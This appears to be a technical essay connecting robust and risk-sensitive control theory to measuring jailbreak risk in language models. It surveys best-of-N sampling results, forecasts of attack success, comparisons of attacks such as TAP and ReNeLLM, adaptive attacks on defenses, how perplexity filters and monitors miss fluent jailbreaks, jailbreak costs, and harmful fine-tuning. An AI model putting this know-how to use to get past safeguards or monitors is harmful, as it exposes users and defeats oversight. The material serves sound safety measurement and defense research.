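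Noise of level $s$ gives a variable with restoring strength $c$ a variance of $s^2/(2c)$. The average of the two variances is smallest when the strengths are proportional to the noise levels, which gives strengths of 10 and 1. This seems sensible because the first variable is much noisier.

An adversary can push in any direction, not just the noisy one. Forcing a variable with restoring strength $c$ to escape takes an action of $c$, twice the climb of $c/2$. The adversary therefore pushes along the second direction, where $c = 1$ and escape takes an action of 1. Splitting the restoring strength equally, into 5.5 and 5.5, raises the minimum action to 5.5, the highest value any division allows. The equal split also has the lowest gain, $1/5.5$ instead of $1$.

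The table compares these designs with a third, which maximizes the time before random noise causes an escape. To leading order, this third design makes $c_1/1^2$ equal to $c_2/0.1^2$.

| Goal | $c_1$ and $c_2$ | Average variance | Mean time to accidental escape | Action an adversary needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average variance | 10 and 1 | 0.028 | about 650 | 1 |
| Best worst case | 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.046 | about 19 | 5.5 |
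| Longest wait under noise | 10.89 and 0.11 | 0.046 | about 1,400 | 0.11 |

The equal split raises the average variance by about two-thirds, but it makes accidental escapes about 35 times as frequent. The third design has the fewest accidental escapes but is by far the easiest to attack. Noise in the second direction is weak and would rarely cause an escape, so this design leaves that direction almost undefended.

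Noise tests would not reveal the weakness of the first design. Its accidental escapes happen almost entirely along the first direction, because noise would take on the order of $e^{100}$ units of time to cause one along the second. An engineer who studied these escapes would conclude that the first direction needed more protection, and would make the adversary's task easier by moving restoring strength there.

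The worst-case design also tolerates larger modeling errors. If the true dynamics differ from the model by some function of the state, engineers can treat the difference as a disturbance generated by the system itself. If the size of this disturbance is at most $\delta$ times the distance from the safe state, the system still recovers when $\gamma\delta < 1$, because the disturbance then causes too little displacement to sustain itself. The equal split tolerates any $\delta$ below 5.5, while the first design tolerates only $\delta$ below 1. This reasoning is a case of the small gain theorem, which Dupuis and colleagues extended to systems with random noise.

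### Risk-sensitive control

Average-case and worst-case design are closely related through a third method. Risk-sensitive control minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\theta J}\right],$$

where $J$ is the random cost, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under the probability law $P$ of the noise, and $\theta > 0$ sets how heavily large costs count. For very small $\theta$ the expression is close to the average cost.

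*Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (Al Ahdab and Leth, 2026) illustrates the idea with a choice between a certain cost of 5 and a coin toss that costs either 10 or nothing. Both options cost 5 on average, but with $\theta = 0.2$ the coin toss has a risk-sensitive cost of 7.17, so a risk-averse controller chooses the certain cost.

An adversary who can bias the coin leads to the same number. Let $P'$ be the law that the adversary chooses. Its relative entropy $D(P'\|P)$ is the average, under $P'$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier $P'$ makes an outcome than $P$ does. It is zero when the two laws are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The duality formula is

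$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\theta J}\right] = \max_{P'}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[J] - \frac{1}{\theta}D(P'\|P)\right\}.$$

The risk-sensitive cost is the largest value, over all alternative laws, of the average cost minus a penalty for departing from the original law. In the coin example, the adversary makes the higher-cost side come up 88% of the time. This raises the average cost to 8.81, and subtracting the penalty of 1.64 leaves 7.17.

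The formula also guarantees that, even if the assumed law is wrong, the average cost under the true law is at most the risk-sensitive cost under the assumed law plus $D/\theta$. If the coin actually lands on the high-cost side 70% of the time, the bound is 7.58 and the actual average is 7.

For a system with noise of strength $\varepsilon$, choosing another law amounts to adding a push to the noise, and the relative entropy is the average action of that push divided by $\varepsilon$. Engineers can set $\theta = 1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ and let $J$ be half the output energy. The risk-sensitive cost then becomes

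$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int\left(|z|^2 - \gamma^2|w|^2\right)dt\right],$$

which is the H-infinity game with random noise still acting on the system. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the noise disappears, and a deterministic game remains.

David Jacobson introduced the exponential criterion in 1973 and found the equivalent game for linear systems with quadratic costs. According to *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023), Glover and Doyle began the work connecting the criterion to robust control. *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games* (Fleming, 2006) sets out the convergence to a game for nonlinear systems over a fixed period. In the limiting game, the adversary knows the controller's current action before choosing its push. This advantage makes no difference if the controller cannot change how strongly the noise acts.

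For the single variable $dx/dt = -cx + w$, we can see how the two kinds of design meet. The long-run risk-sensitive cost per unit of time is

$$\frac{\gamma^2\varepsilon}{2}\left(c - \sqrt{c^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}}\right).$$

For very large $\gamma$, the risk-sensitive cost is $\varepsilon/(4c)$, half the ordinary variance. As $\gamma$ falls, the cost rises, reaching twice that value at $\gamma = 1/c$. Below $1/c$ it is infinite, because the exponential weight on large excursions grows faster than their probability shrinks. This threshold is exactly the system's H-infinity gain, even though the calculation starts from random noise.

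### Keeping a system inside its basin

The costs so far penalize displacement at every moment, but engineers who mainly want to prevent escapes may not care about small movements inside the basin. Let $\tau$ be the time of the first escape. Maximizing its average is an obvious goal, but a high average can hide a serious chance of an early escape. Engineers can instead choose the control that maximizes

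$$-\varepsilon\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-b\tau/\varepsilon}\right],$$

where $b > 0$ sets how strongly early escapes count. Atar, Dupuis and Shwartz (2003), in *An Escape-Time Criterion for Queueing Networks*, use this kind of criterion to keep queues from overflowing, and refer to a 1997 paper by Dupuis and McEneaney for its interpretation in terms of robust control.

Befekadu and Antsaklis (2014), in *On the risk-sensitive escape control for diffusion processes*, write out the corresponding worst case. For any fixed control, the criterion equals

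$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^{\tau}|v|^2\,dt + b\,\tau\right],$$

where $v$ is a push that an adversary adds to the noise. The adversary wants to force an escape as cheaply as possible and pays both for its action and for the time it takes. The controller wants to make this total as large as possible.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Escape Control for Degenerate Diffusion Processes* (Boué and Dupuis, 2001) considers a controlled system that a small amount of noise can push out of a given set. The noise may be missing in some directions. The paper proves that as the noise vanishes, the best achievable value of the criterion converges to the value of a deterministic game with the same costs. The proof also shows that if the noise is weak enough, engineers can use a nearly optimal strategy for this game, which involves no probabilities, to build a nearly optimal control for the noisy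 system.

In the running example, with no control, an adversary with a time penalty of $b = 0.05$ per unit crosses from the safe state to the edge in about 2.5 units. Its action is 0.54, slightly more than the minimum of 0.5, because a faster crossing reduces the time penalty. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the same calculation bounds the chance of an accidental escape within those 2.5 units at about 4 in 10 billion, ignoring factors that vary more slowly than the exponential. As $b$ goes to zero, the value of the deterministic game approaches the barrier $V$. A controller that maximizes the barrier then gives the longest wait before an escape under weak noise, to leading order, and requires the most action from an adversary.

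The two goals coincide only if every push requires the same action from the adversary as from the noise. In the game derived from the noise, the push $v$ passes through the same channel as the noise, so in the example with two variables the second component of the push is only $0.1\,v_2$. A given push in the second direction therefore requires 100 times as much action as the same push in the first. The best defense against this adversary is the design with strengths 10.89 and 0.11, but a real attacker with equal access to both directions could defeat that design with an action of 0.11. In the systems that Befekadu and Antsaklis study, noise enters only the first of several linked parts, so the adversary in their game can push only there. A controller designed for that game may give no protection against someone who can push another part directly.

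*Stochastic exit time problems arising in process control* (Clark and Vinter, 2012) applies the escape criterion to a flow-control problem from process engineering and identifies a class of games whose best controls are easy to compute. *An escape time interpretation of robust control* (Cho and Kasa, 2014) considers a policymaker who wants to keep an economy from crossing a critical threshold and is penalized only if it does. The policymaker knows the correct model but still finds the best policy by solving a standard robust control problem. So engineers may have reason to use worst-case methods even when they trust their model and expect no adversary.

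### Is worst-case design too conservative?

Critics object that worst-case design sacrifices everyday performance to guard against disturbances that may never happen. Fleming calls the traditional approach of minimizing the largest possible cost "ultraconservative", because it treats every disturbance as equally likely. But Tedrake notes that designing for good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular case.

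The equal split in the two-variable example shows that the objection has some merit. If no one ever attacks the system, the equal split causes 35 times as many accidents as the least-variance design and brings no benefit. If someone with an action budget of 2 attacks, the least-variance design fails on the first attempt, while the equal split doesn't fail at all. Which design is better depends on how likely an attack is and how bad an escape would be, and the H-infinity criterion includes neither.

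Engineers can also choose a design in between, for example by minimizing the average cost while requiring a certain level of worst-case protection. If they require an escape to take an action of at least 3, the best strengths are 8 and 3. Compared with the least-variance design, this triples the action an adversary needs and raises the variance by only 17%, but the mean time to an accidental escape falls from about 650 to about 126.

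Engineers can also limit the adversary to probability laws within a fixed relative entropy of the one they assumed, then minimize the worst average cost among those laws. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) uses relative-entropy penalties to model decision makers who distrust their own probabilities. As the limit grows, the design moves from near the average case toward the deterministic worst case.

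A limit on relative entropy restricts the adversary only on average, so the adversary can concentrate its effort in a few attempts. In the running example at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, an adversary needs a relative entropy of 20 to make escape certain, which corresponds to the full action of 0.5. With a limit of 1, it can't do this in every attempt, but it can launch a full attack in about 6% of attempts and do nothing in the rest. This raises the probability of escape by a factor of about 30 million, even though the average action is only a twentieth of the barrier. If one escape would be a disaster, engineers should also limit the size of each attack.

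Relative entropy also excludes some realistic errors. Any event that is impossible under the original law must also be impossible under the alternative. For a system driven by Brownian noise, Dupuis and colleagues explain that the alternative may add a push but may not change the strength of the noise, because even a slight change makes the relative entropy infinite. A controller designed this way therefore has no guarantee if engineers have underestimated $\varepsilon$. Dupuis and colleagues show how to fix this by starting from a different noise model.

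Distributionally robust control means designing against a whole set of probability laws, and engineers can define that set with measures other than relative entropy. One is the transport distance, the least average distance outcomes must move to turn one law into another. This distance is small when every outcome moves slightly, even if the original law gave the new outcomes no probability. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) uses a smoothed version of it. An adversary under a transport limit can exploit small shifts that relative entropy would rule out, but it may have trouble making a rare, distant outcome more common, which an entropy-limited adversary could do easily. Neither set contains the other, so engineers have to decide which errors they consider plausible.

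### A model, a norm and a finite budget

All of these methods require a model of how the system responds to pushes. The dissipation inequality has to hold at every state in the region and for every permitted push, which a million successful tests do not establish. The model can be inexact, because the small gain theorem can cover its errors, but someone has to prove a bound on those errors. Even with a perfect model, the calculation may be too large. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid with 100 points per variable takes a million points for three variables and $10^{20}$ for ten. Linear systems avoid this problem because their storage functions are quadratic, so a matrix is enough to describe one.

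The guarantee also covers only disturbances up to a stated, finite size. Robust control doesn't include a way to determine how large a disturbance a real adversary can produce, so engineers need to estimate that from what the adversary can reach, how long it has and what the attack would cost.

Engineers also need a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a push, and their choice can determine which design is best. If they measure pushes equally in both directions, the equal split of 5.5 and 5.5 has the lowest gain. If they measure each push in units of the noise level in its direction, strengths of 10 and 1 have the lowest gain, so the least-variance design is also the best worst-case design. Both calculations are correct, but they describe adversaries with different abilities. An appropriate norm assigns a small size to the pushes that a real attacker can make easily. It is uncertain whether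 such a norm exists for attacks on language models.

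## When an escape probability still applies to an attacker

Engineers can measure how often a chatbot behaves unsafely in ordinary use and report the result as an escape rate. There is a short argument that they should not use this rate to predict what an attacker will achieve:

1. An escape rate has a meaning only relative to a probability law for the disturbance.
2. A measured rate predicts later escapes only if that law does not respond to the system's weak points.
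3. An attacker's disturbances do respond to them.
4. So a measured rate does not predict an attacker's success, and engineers need a bound that covers every disturbance within a budget.

One main objection is that many attackers may just try again, in which case an escape rate does apply to them. The other is that a bound over a budget is useful only if someone can define a budget for text.

### A chosen prompt still has a probability

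A rate needs a probability law, but the law can describe a chatbot's responses instead of the attacker. Chatbots normally pick each token at random from a distribution that they compute from the text so far, so even a carefully chosen prompt has some probability $p$ of drawing an unsafe answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what happens when someone keeps repeating a harmful request. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without a jailbreak. They first took the reply each model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Then they drew 10,000 random replies to every request and used another language model to judge which ones were harmful.

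| Model | Requests answered harmfully in the single likeliest reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many replies, the judge's mistakes add up too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge that wrongly flags a share $f$ of replies will report at least one false success in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-f)^K$. At 10,000 tries, one false alarm in every 7,400 replies would produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the same rate would have produced 74% for Olmo-3-7B as well. If the false-alarm rate was the same for all five models, false alarms account for at most 17.9% of the requests, so most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

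### Forecasting from the first hundred tries

For a single request with a $p$ of 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 independent tries and 98% after 400. A set of requests behaves differently because $p$ varies between requests. Suppose $p$ is 2% for half the requests and zero for the other half. The average is still 1%, but no number of tries will raise the share of successful requests above 50%.

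Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method, SABER, around this variation. They assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Near zero, its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$ for some positive $\alpha$. A request is likely to resist $N$ tries only if its $p$ is below roughly $1/N$, and the share of such requests is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. The share $F(N)$ that resists all $N$ tries therefore follows a power law, and engineers can extend it from a small number of tries $n$ to a larger number:

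$$F(N) \approx F(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 30% of requests resist 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, about 12% will resist 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. From 100 tries per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true $p$, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it sets $p$ to zero for any request that failed in all 100 tries, and so predicts that the request will never succeed.

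The number of tries can also affect which attack looks more dangerous. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with one try, random changes to the letters of a request worked less often than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By 15 tries the random changes worked more often, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

These experiments show that the argument against escape rates is too strict, because a rate can describe a disturbance designed to cause escape as long as its distribution does not change between the measurement and the attack. Two of the three attacks came from models trained to write jailbreaks, so their prompts came from a search for weak points. But that search ended before the test began. The tries in the test were independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the forecasts worked. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted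 values apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change when any of these does.

### Barrier models of jailbreaks

A Beta distribution describes how $p$ varies but doesn't explain why. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a mechanism borrowed from physics, in which a harmful reply has to cross a barrier between a safe basin and an unsafe one. Every try alters the request at random, and the chance of a harmful reply is

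$$p = e^{-(a + h/T)}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. The part $a$ of the barrier is fixed for each request, while $h$ changes with every random alteration. As in Kramers' formula, the chance of crossing falls exponentially with barrier height, but only $h$ is divided by the noise level. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of $a$ across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that sets the typical size of $h$, and the correlation between that parameter and $a$.

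Biroli could test the division into two parts by changing the temperature. Suppose a request has a $p$ of 2% at $T=1$, and $a$ is 2. If the whole barrier were divided by $T$, halving the temperature would lower $p$ to 0.04%. In Biroli's model only $h$ is divided by $T$, so $p$ falls to 0.3%. At four temperatures not used in the fit, the single barrier's error was 3.7 to 7.5 times as large as the two-part barrier's. This is weaker evidence for a real barrier than it may seem, because a language model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by $T$ before it samples, so some dependence on $1/T$ would appear even without any basins.

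Biroli also fitted the model to 100 random alterations of each of 400 harmful requests, then used it to predict the share of requests that would resist 10,000 alterations. For two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with factors of about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution. However, the fit used 300 replies to every alteration, or 30,000 replies per request, which is three times as many as the attack it forecast. Biroli also set the strength of the random alterations separately for each language model, aiming for success rates of 1–5%, so the fitted barriers don't rank the language models by safety.

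These forecasts all predict a judge's verdicts, which may differ from actual harm. In a blind human check, only 14% of the replies flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The model extrapolated about as well with the stricter judge, but the barriers were higher.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. In Biroli's model, requests with an extremely small $p$ are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises with the number of tries instead of staying fixed. In the experiments it rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose the form

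$$F(N) \sim C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

The constant $\mu$ is above zero when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of a harmful answer. Models sampled without a jailbreak followed a plain power law. Adding hostile text to the prompt shifted weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B to the much faster exponential decline, while a stronger GPT model still followed a power law.

Biroli thinks such a shift can come from the size of the test set. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends on that one request, and it becomes exponential because the request has a fixed chance of success per try. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets, the curves for smaller subsets became exponential sooner, as expected under this explanation. But Biroli's experiments used random alterations, whereas Halder and colleagues saw the shift with hostile text, so the disagreement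 remains open. Another complication is that some requests in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) succeed on nearly every try, while many never succeed in 100. No single Beta distribution fits both groups, so the paper adds a separate group of requests with a $p$ of exactly zero.

The choice of curve greatly changes the forecast. Suppose 10% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 tries. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.4, about 1.6% of requests will still not have succeeded after 10,000 tries. If four-fifths of that 10% will effectively never succeed, the figure never drops below 8%. If each request in the 10% has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding per try, almost none will be left after 10,000. The forecasts depend mostly on the requests that have not yet succeeded, so the first 100 tries provide little information about which forecast is right.

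Biroli also excludes iterative attacks, in which each try uses the results of earlier ones. The model requires every alteration to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so it describes only attackers who retry at random.

### A barrier without a probability law

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier differently, to bound every path across it. A diffusion language model starts with a blank reply and fills in the positions over a series of steps. At each step, the researchers divide the probability of refusal words such as "sorry" by that of compliant words such as "sure" at each blank position, then add up the logarithms of these ratios. The reply is in the safe basin if the total is positive and in the harmful one if it is negative.

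To move the total from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ within a time $\tau$, the model's predictions have to change with a "kinetic energy" of at least

$$\frac{4\delta^2}{\tau\,m\,G^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest number of blank positions during the crossing and $G$ measures how strongly the total responds to changes in the predictions. Like the action, this cost increases with the square of the distance and falls when the crossing takes longer. It also applies to a chosen path as much as to a random one.

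However, this energy only measures how fast the model's predictions change, so an attacker can't run out of it. The bound therefore restricts an attacker only if a detector stops replies that change too fast. An attack that starts close to the edge needs very little energy. The total covers only blank positions, so it also changes whenever the model fills one in, and the formula doesn't count that change.

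Bach and colleagues built detectors from these ideas and tested them by varying the strength of one known attack and the timing of another. Every version that evaded the detectors also failed to produce harmful content. They left testing against attackers who optimize to evade the detectors to future work, so nobody knows whether such an attacker could avoid detection and still produce harmful content.

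### Searching like an attacker, then correcting for it

Random retrying is an inefficient way to measure small probabilities. If a model gives a harmful reply to a request once in 10,000 tries, a sample of 500 replies has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. Importance sampling solves this by making harmful replies common and then correcting the estimate for that change. Forgoston and Moore recommend this method for escapes caused by noise.

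Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives the reply $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that an altered, less safe version gives it. With $h(y)=1$ for a harmful reply and $0$ for any other,

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)\right].$$

Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each of its harmful replies is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, and the average over all replies is half of that, or one in 10,000. Engineers can get the right answer from 500 of the altered model's replies, because about 250 of them are harmful. A sample of 500 from the original model would probably contain no harmful replies.

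Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding to the internal activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. To keep the correction factors from varying too much, they tuned the vector's strength and could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens of a reply. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

An engineer who alters a model to make harmful replies more likely is searching for them much as an attacker would. The attacker stops after finding one, but the engineer then calculates how much more likely the alteration made it. A deliberate search can therefore give a correct probability, but only for someone who sends the same request to the unaltered model. The method also requires access to the model's weights. If the altered model never gives a kind of harmful reply that the original sometimes gives,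 the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the results will show the error.

Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure how much $p$ depends on wording. They had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewordings often changed $p$ by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand for the most effective rewording, an increase of about 300 million times. Plain sampling can't check an estimate as small as the first, but it did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who can choose a different wording will succeed.

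If engineers know how $p$ varies across the requests they expect, they can include this variation in a forecast. Let $H(t)$ be the share of requests with a $p$ of at most $t$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $t$ is then $1-H(t)^n$. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%, but they split the rewordings at random, which made the two groups alike. The forecast may work equally well for ordinary users, whose requests this month resemble last month's, but it may not for an attacker, who deliberately looks for unusual requests.

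### When the attacker changes the method

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much attackers gain by searching. It compared 11 known attacks on the same 200 harmful requests and five models, giving each attack the same number of calls to the target model. The results partly support the objection that retrying is enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, random alterations succeeded on 43.5% of requests within five calls, while TAP, an attack in which another language model guides the search, succeeded on 60.5%. Within 100 calls, random alterations succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%. Averaged over the five models, random alterations succeeded on 81.3% of requests, more than all but one of the attacks that use another model to search.

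The exception was ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 98.7% of requests after an average of 3.9 calls. The difference was especially large against OpenAI's GPT-4o, where random alterations succeeded on 54.5% of requests within 100 calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.5% after an average of 3.8. An engineer who had measured only random retrying would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do with a few calls.

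Each of these attacks still has its own success curve, including the ones that learn from the model's answers. The curve is a good forecast if someone runs the same program against the same model again, but it does not predict how a new program will do. After comparing the existing attacks, He and colleagues combined some of their strengths into a new attack that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls.

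Defenders face the same problem when attackers respond to a new defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. The original measurements may have been correct for the attacks the defenders used, but they failed as predictions because the attackers changed their methods after seeing the defense. The argument against escape rates is right about such attackers.

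### What would a budget for text measure?

When an attacker changes methods, engineers want a bound that holds for every attack of limited size. An H-infinity bound, for instance, limits the output energy per unit of disturbance energy. To use a similar bound for a chatbot, engineers have to decide what makes one prompt a larger disturbance than another.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that there is no meaningful limit on how much a jailbreak may change the input. Researchers have a reason to consider only small changes to pictures. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so an attack is interesting only if the picture still shows a cat. But a chatbot should never give dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt. Complying with a long role-play that shares no words with the original request is as much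 of a failure as complying with a request that has three altered letters.

Allowing every possible prompt doesn't work either. As Rando and colleagues note, someone can ask a model to repeat a harmful text already in the prompt. The output is then harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing new. A bound that counts this as an escape would fail for almost any useful model. To exclude such cases, engineers have to judge what the attacker gained, which they can't determine from any measure of distance between prompts.

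A mathematically correct bound on small changes can still leave out the attacks that matter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's vulnerability from how consistently it responds to slightly altered inputs. The paper states that this limit does not cover jailbreaks and suggests fitting a curve to data to estimate vulnerability to them. That estimate is a measured rate rather than a bound, so it has all the problems of a rate.

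Engineers could instead measure how unusual the wording is. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens appears in a collection of about a trillion tokens. They used the counts to compute a prompt's perplexity, which is high when its tokens seldom follow one another in ordinary text. Their budget allows a prompt only if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below about 38,000, a limit set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

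This budget is precise, takes little compute to check and is the same for every model. It stopped the original version of the strongest attack in the comparison, because that attack produced very unusual strings. But a version adapted to stay below the limit succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten models, compared with 89% without the limit. On Llama2-7b, the limit reduced success more, from 82% to 63%.

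An attacker who writes fluent prose does not need to adapt. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that a perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records it checked, because the jailbreaks looked like ordinary text. A separate monitor for whole conversations missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The budget of Boreiko and colleagues makes attacks easier to compare, but many prompts that work are small by its measure. A limit low enough to exclude them would also exclude a great deal of normal writing.

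### The price of a jailbreak

Engineers can also measure what it took to find the text instead of the text itself. The budget is then a number of queries, a sum of money or an amount of expert work, and the barrier is the smallest budget that produces a jailbreak. This resembles the quasipotential barrier, which is also a minimum, the least forcing needed to cause an escape.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak can show progress that the success rate does not. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team that had tested models with most of the leading AI companies over two years found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tried. A universal jailbreak is a recipe that reliably extracts harmful information over many interactions. The team's success rate was therefore always 100%, even though dedicated safety work had made the jailbreaks significantly harder to find.

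Of the resources an attacker needs, queries are the easiest for a company to control. It can count them, limit them and close the accounts of people who send too many suspicious ones. If an attacker retries at random, a limit also fixes the probability of escape. If $p$ is one in 10,000, an attacker with 100 tries has a 1% chance of success. Someone with 100 such accounts has 10,000 tries and a 63% chance, so the limit works only if the company can recognize the same person behind different accounts.

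Attackers can also reduce calls to the target by preparing prompts with a model of their own. A study by He and colleagues counted calls to the attacker's model separately from calls to the target. ReNeLLM needed few calls to the target partly because it made many calls to the attacker's model beforehand to rewrite its prompts. None of the attacks that use another model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. A strict limit on queries therefore favors attackers who prepare more, and the company cannot observe that preparation.

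The cost in money includes both kinds of call, but it depends heavily on how the attacker searches. If each try costs one cent, then by the estimates for Phi-4, repeating the original wording until it worked would take about 200 billion tries on average and cost two billion dollars. The most effective of the 25 rewordings would take about 670 tries on average and cost less than seven dollars. An attacker who didn't know which rewording was best could cycle through all 25 and pay at most about 170 dollars on average. Estimating the price of a jailbreak from random retries of the original wording would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than ten million.

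The budget of any known attack is only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient budget, because an undiscovered attack may need less. In the running example, the dissipation inequality also gave a lower bound, but no one has an equivalent for jailbreaks that covers every way of writing a prompt.

Nasr and colleagues argue for a higher standard, under which a defense is not secure in the cryptographic sense if an attacker can beat it with a fixed amount of ordinary computing, such as a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That standard is reasonable if a single escape would be catastrophic. For smaller harms, a high cost of attack may be enough protection, because few people will spend a thousand dollars to get something worth fifty.

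That reasoning fails when attackers share what they find. If a universal jailbreak costs 10,000 dollars to discover and 1,000 people use it, the cost is 10 dollars per person, and people with no skill can copy an expert's work. The company then has to compare the cost of discovery with the jailbreak's total value to all of them. It can raise the cost per person by detecting and blocking the jailbreak quickly, so the relevant budget also depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working.

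## Random and chosen changes to weights and activations

The size of a change is easier to measure in a model's weights or activations than in a prompt. Weights and activations are lists of numbers, so researchers can compute the size of any change and compare a random change with a deliberate one of the same size. Language models keep refusing harmful requests under surprisingly large random changes to their weights, but random changes to their activations sometimes make them comply.

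### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues found their "safety basin" in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, four open models with seven or eight billion weights each. They drew a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights along it in steps. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies without a refusal phrase. Once the change exceeded half the size of the weights, the models were completely broken. The count can include gibberish as well as harmful answers, but the models still wrote fluently where it was high.

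Harmful fine-tuning took the models out of the basin. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 failed to refuse 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. A hundred examples raised the figure to 95.4%. Peng and colleagues saved the weights after each of five passes through the hundred examples and plotted them along the line from the original weights to the final ones. A random direction would have shown almost no movement, because it is nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning. Each pass took the model farther from its original weights, and it ended up outside the basin. When they mixed in a hundred safe examples, the model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

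They also proposed using random weight changes to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. Their score is the model's average safety under random changes up to half the size of its weights. Llama 2 scored 85 out of 100 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Vicuna failed to refuse 89.2% of requests, slightly more than Llama 2, as its lower score predicted. This is weak evidence for the score, because the comparison covers only two models and both had lost nearly all their safety.

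The basin also depends on the text in the model's context. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, cut the score of an early Mistral model from 74 to 21. A map of the safe weights under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

### Three directions at the same length

Chen and colleagues, whose smoothing certificate for weights covered only a tiny distance, compared changes to the weights in random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, and tested four skills: refusing harmful requests (AdvBench), general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). They scored each answer as a success or a failure.

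The random change adds to each weight a separate number drawn from a standard normal distribution and multiplied by a scale $\alpha$. With $n$ weights, this change has a length of about $\alpha\sqrt n$. The worst-case change comes from a gradient-based search for the change that does the most damage, with its length reset after each step to match the random one. The fine-tuning changes, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, are the differences between the fine-tuned and original weights, rescaled to the same length. At any given $\alpha$, the changes therefore differ only in direction.

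| Direction | Refusals | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Steady up to an edge, then a collapse | The same, with edges at different distances |
| Worst case | Gone at the smallest step plotted | Gone at the smallest step plotted |
| Fine-tuning on data like the original | Similar to random | Similar to random |
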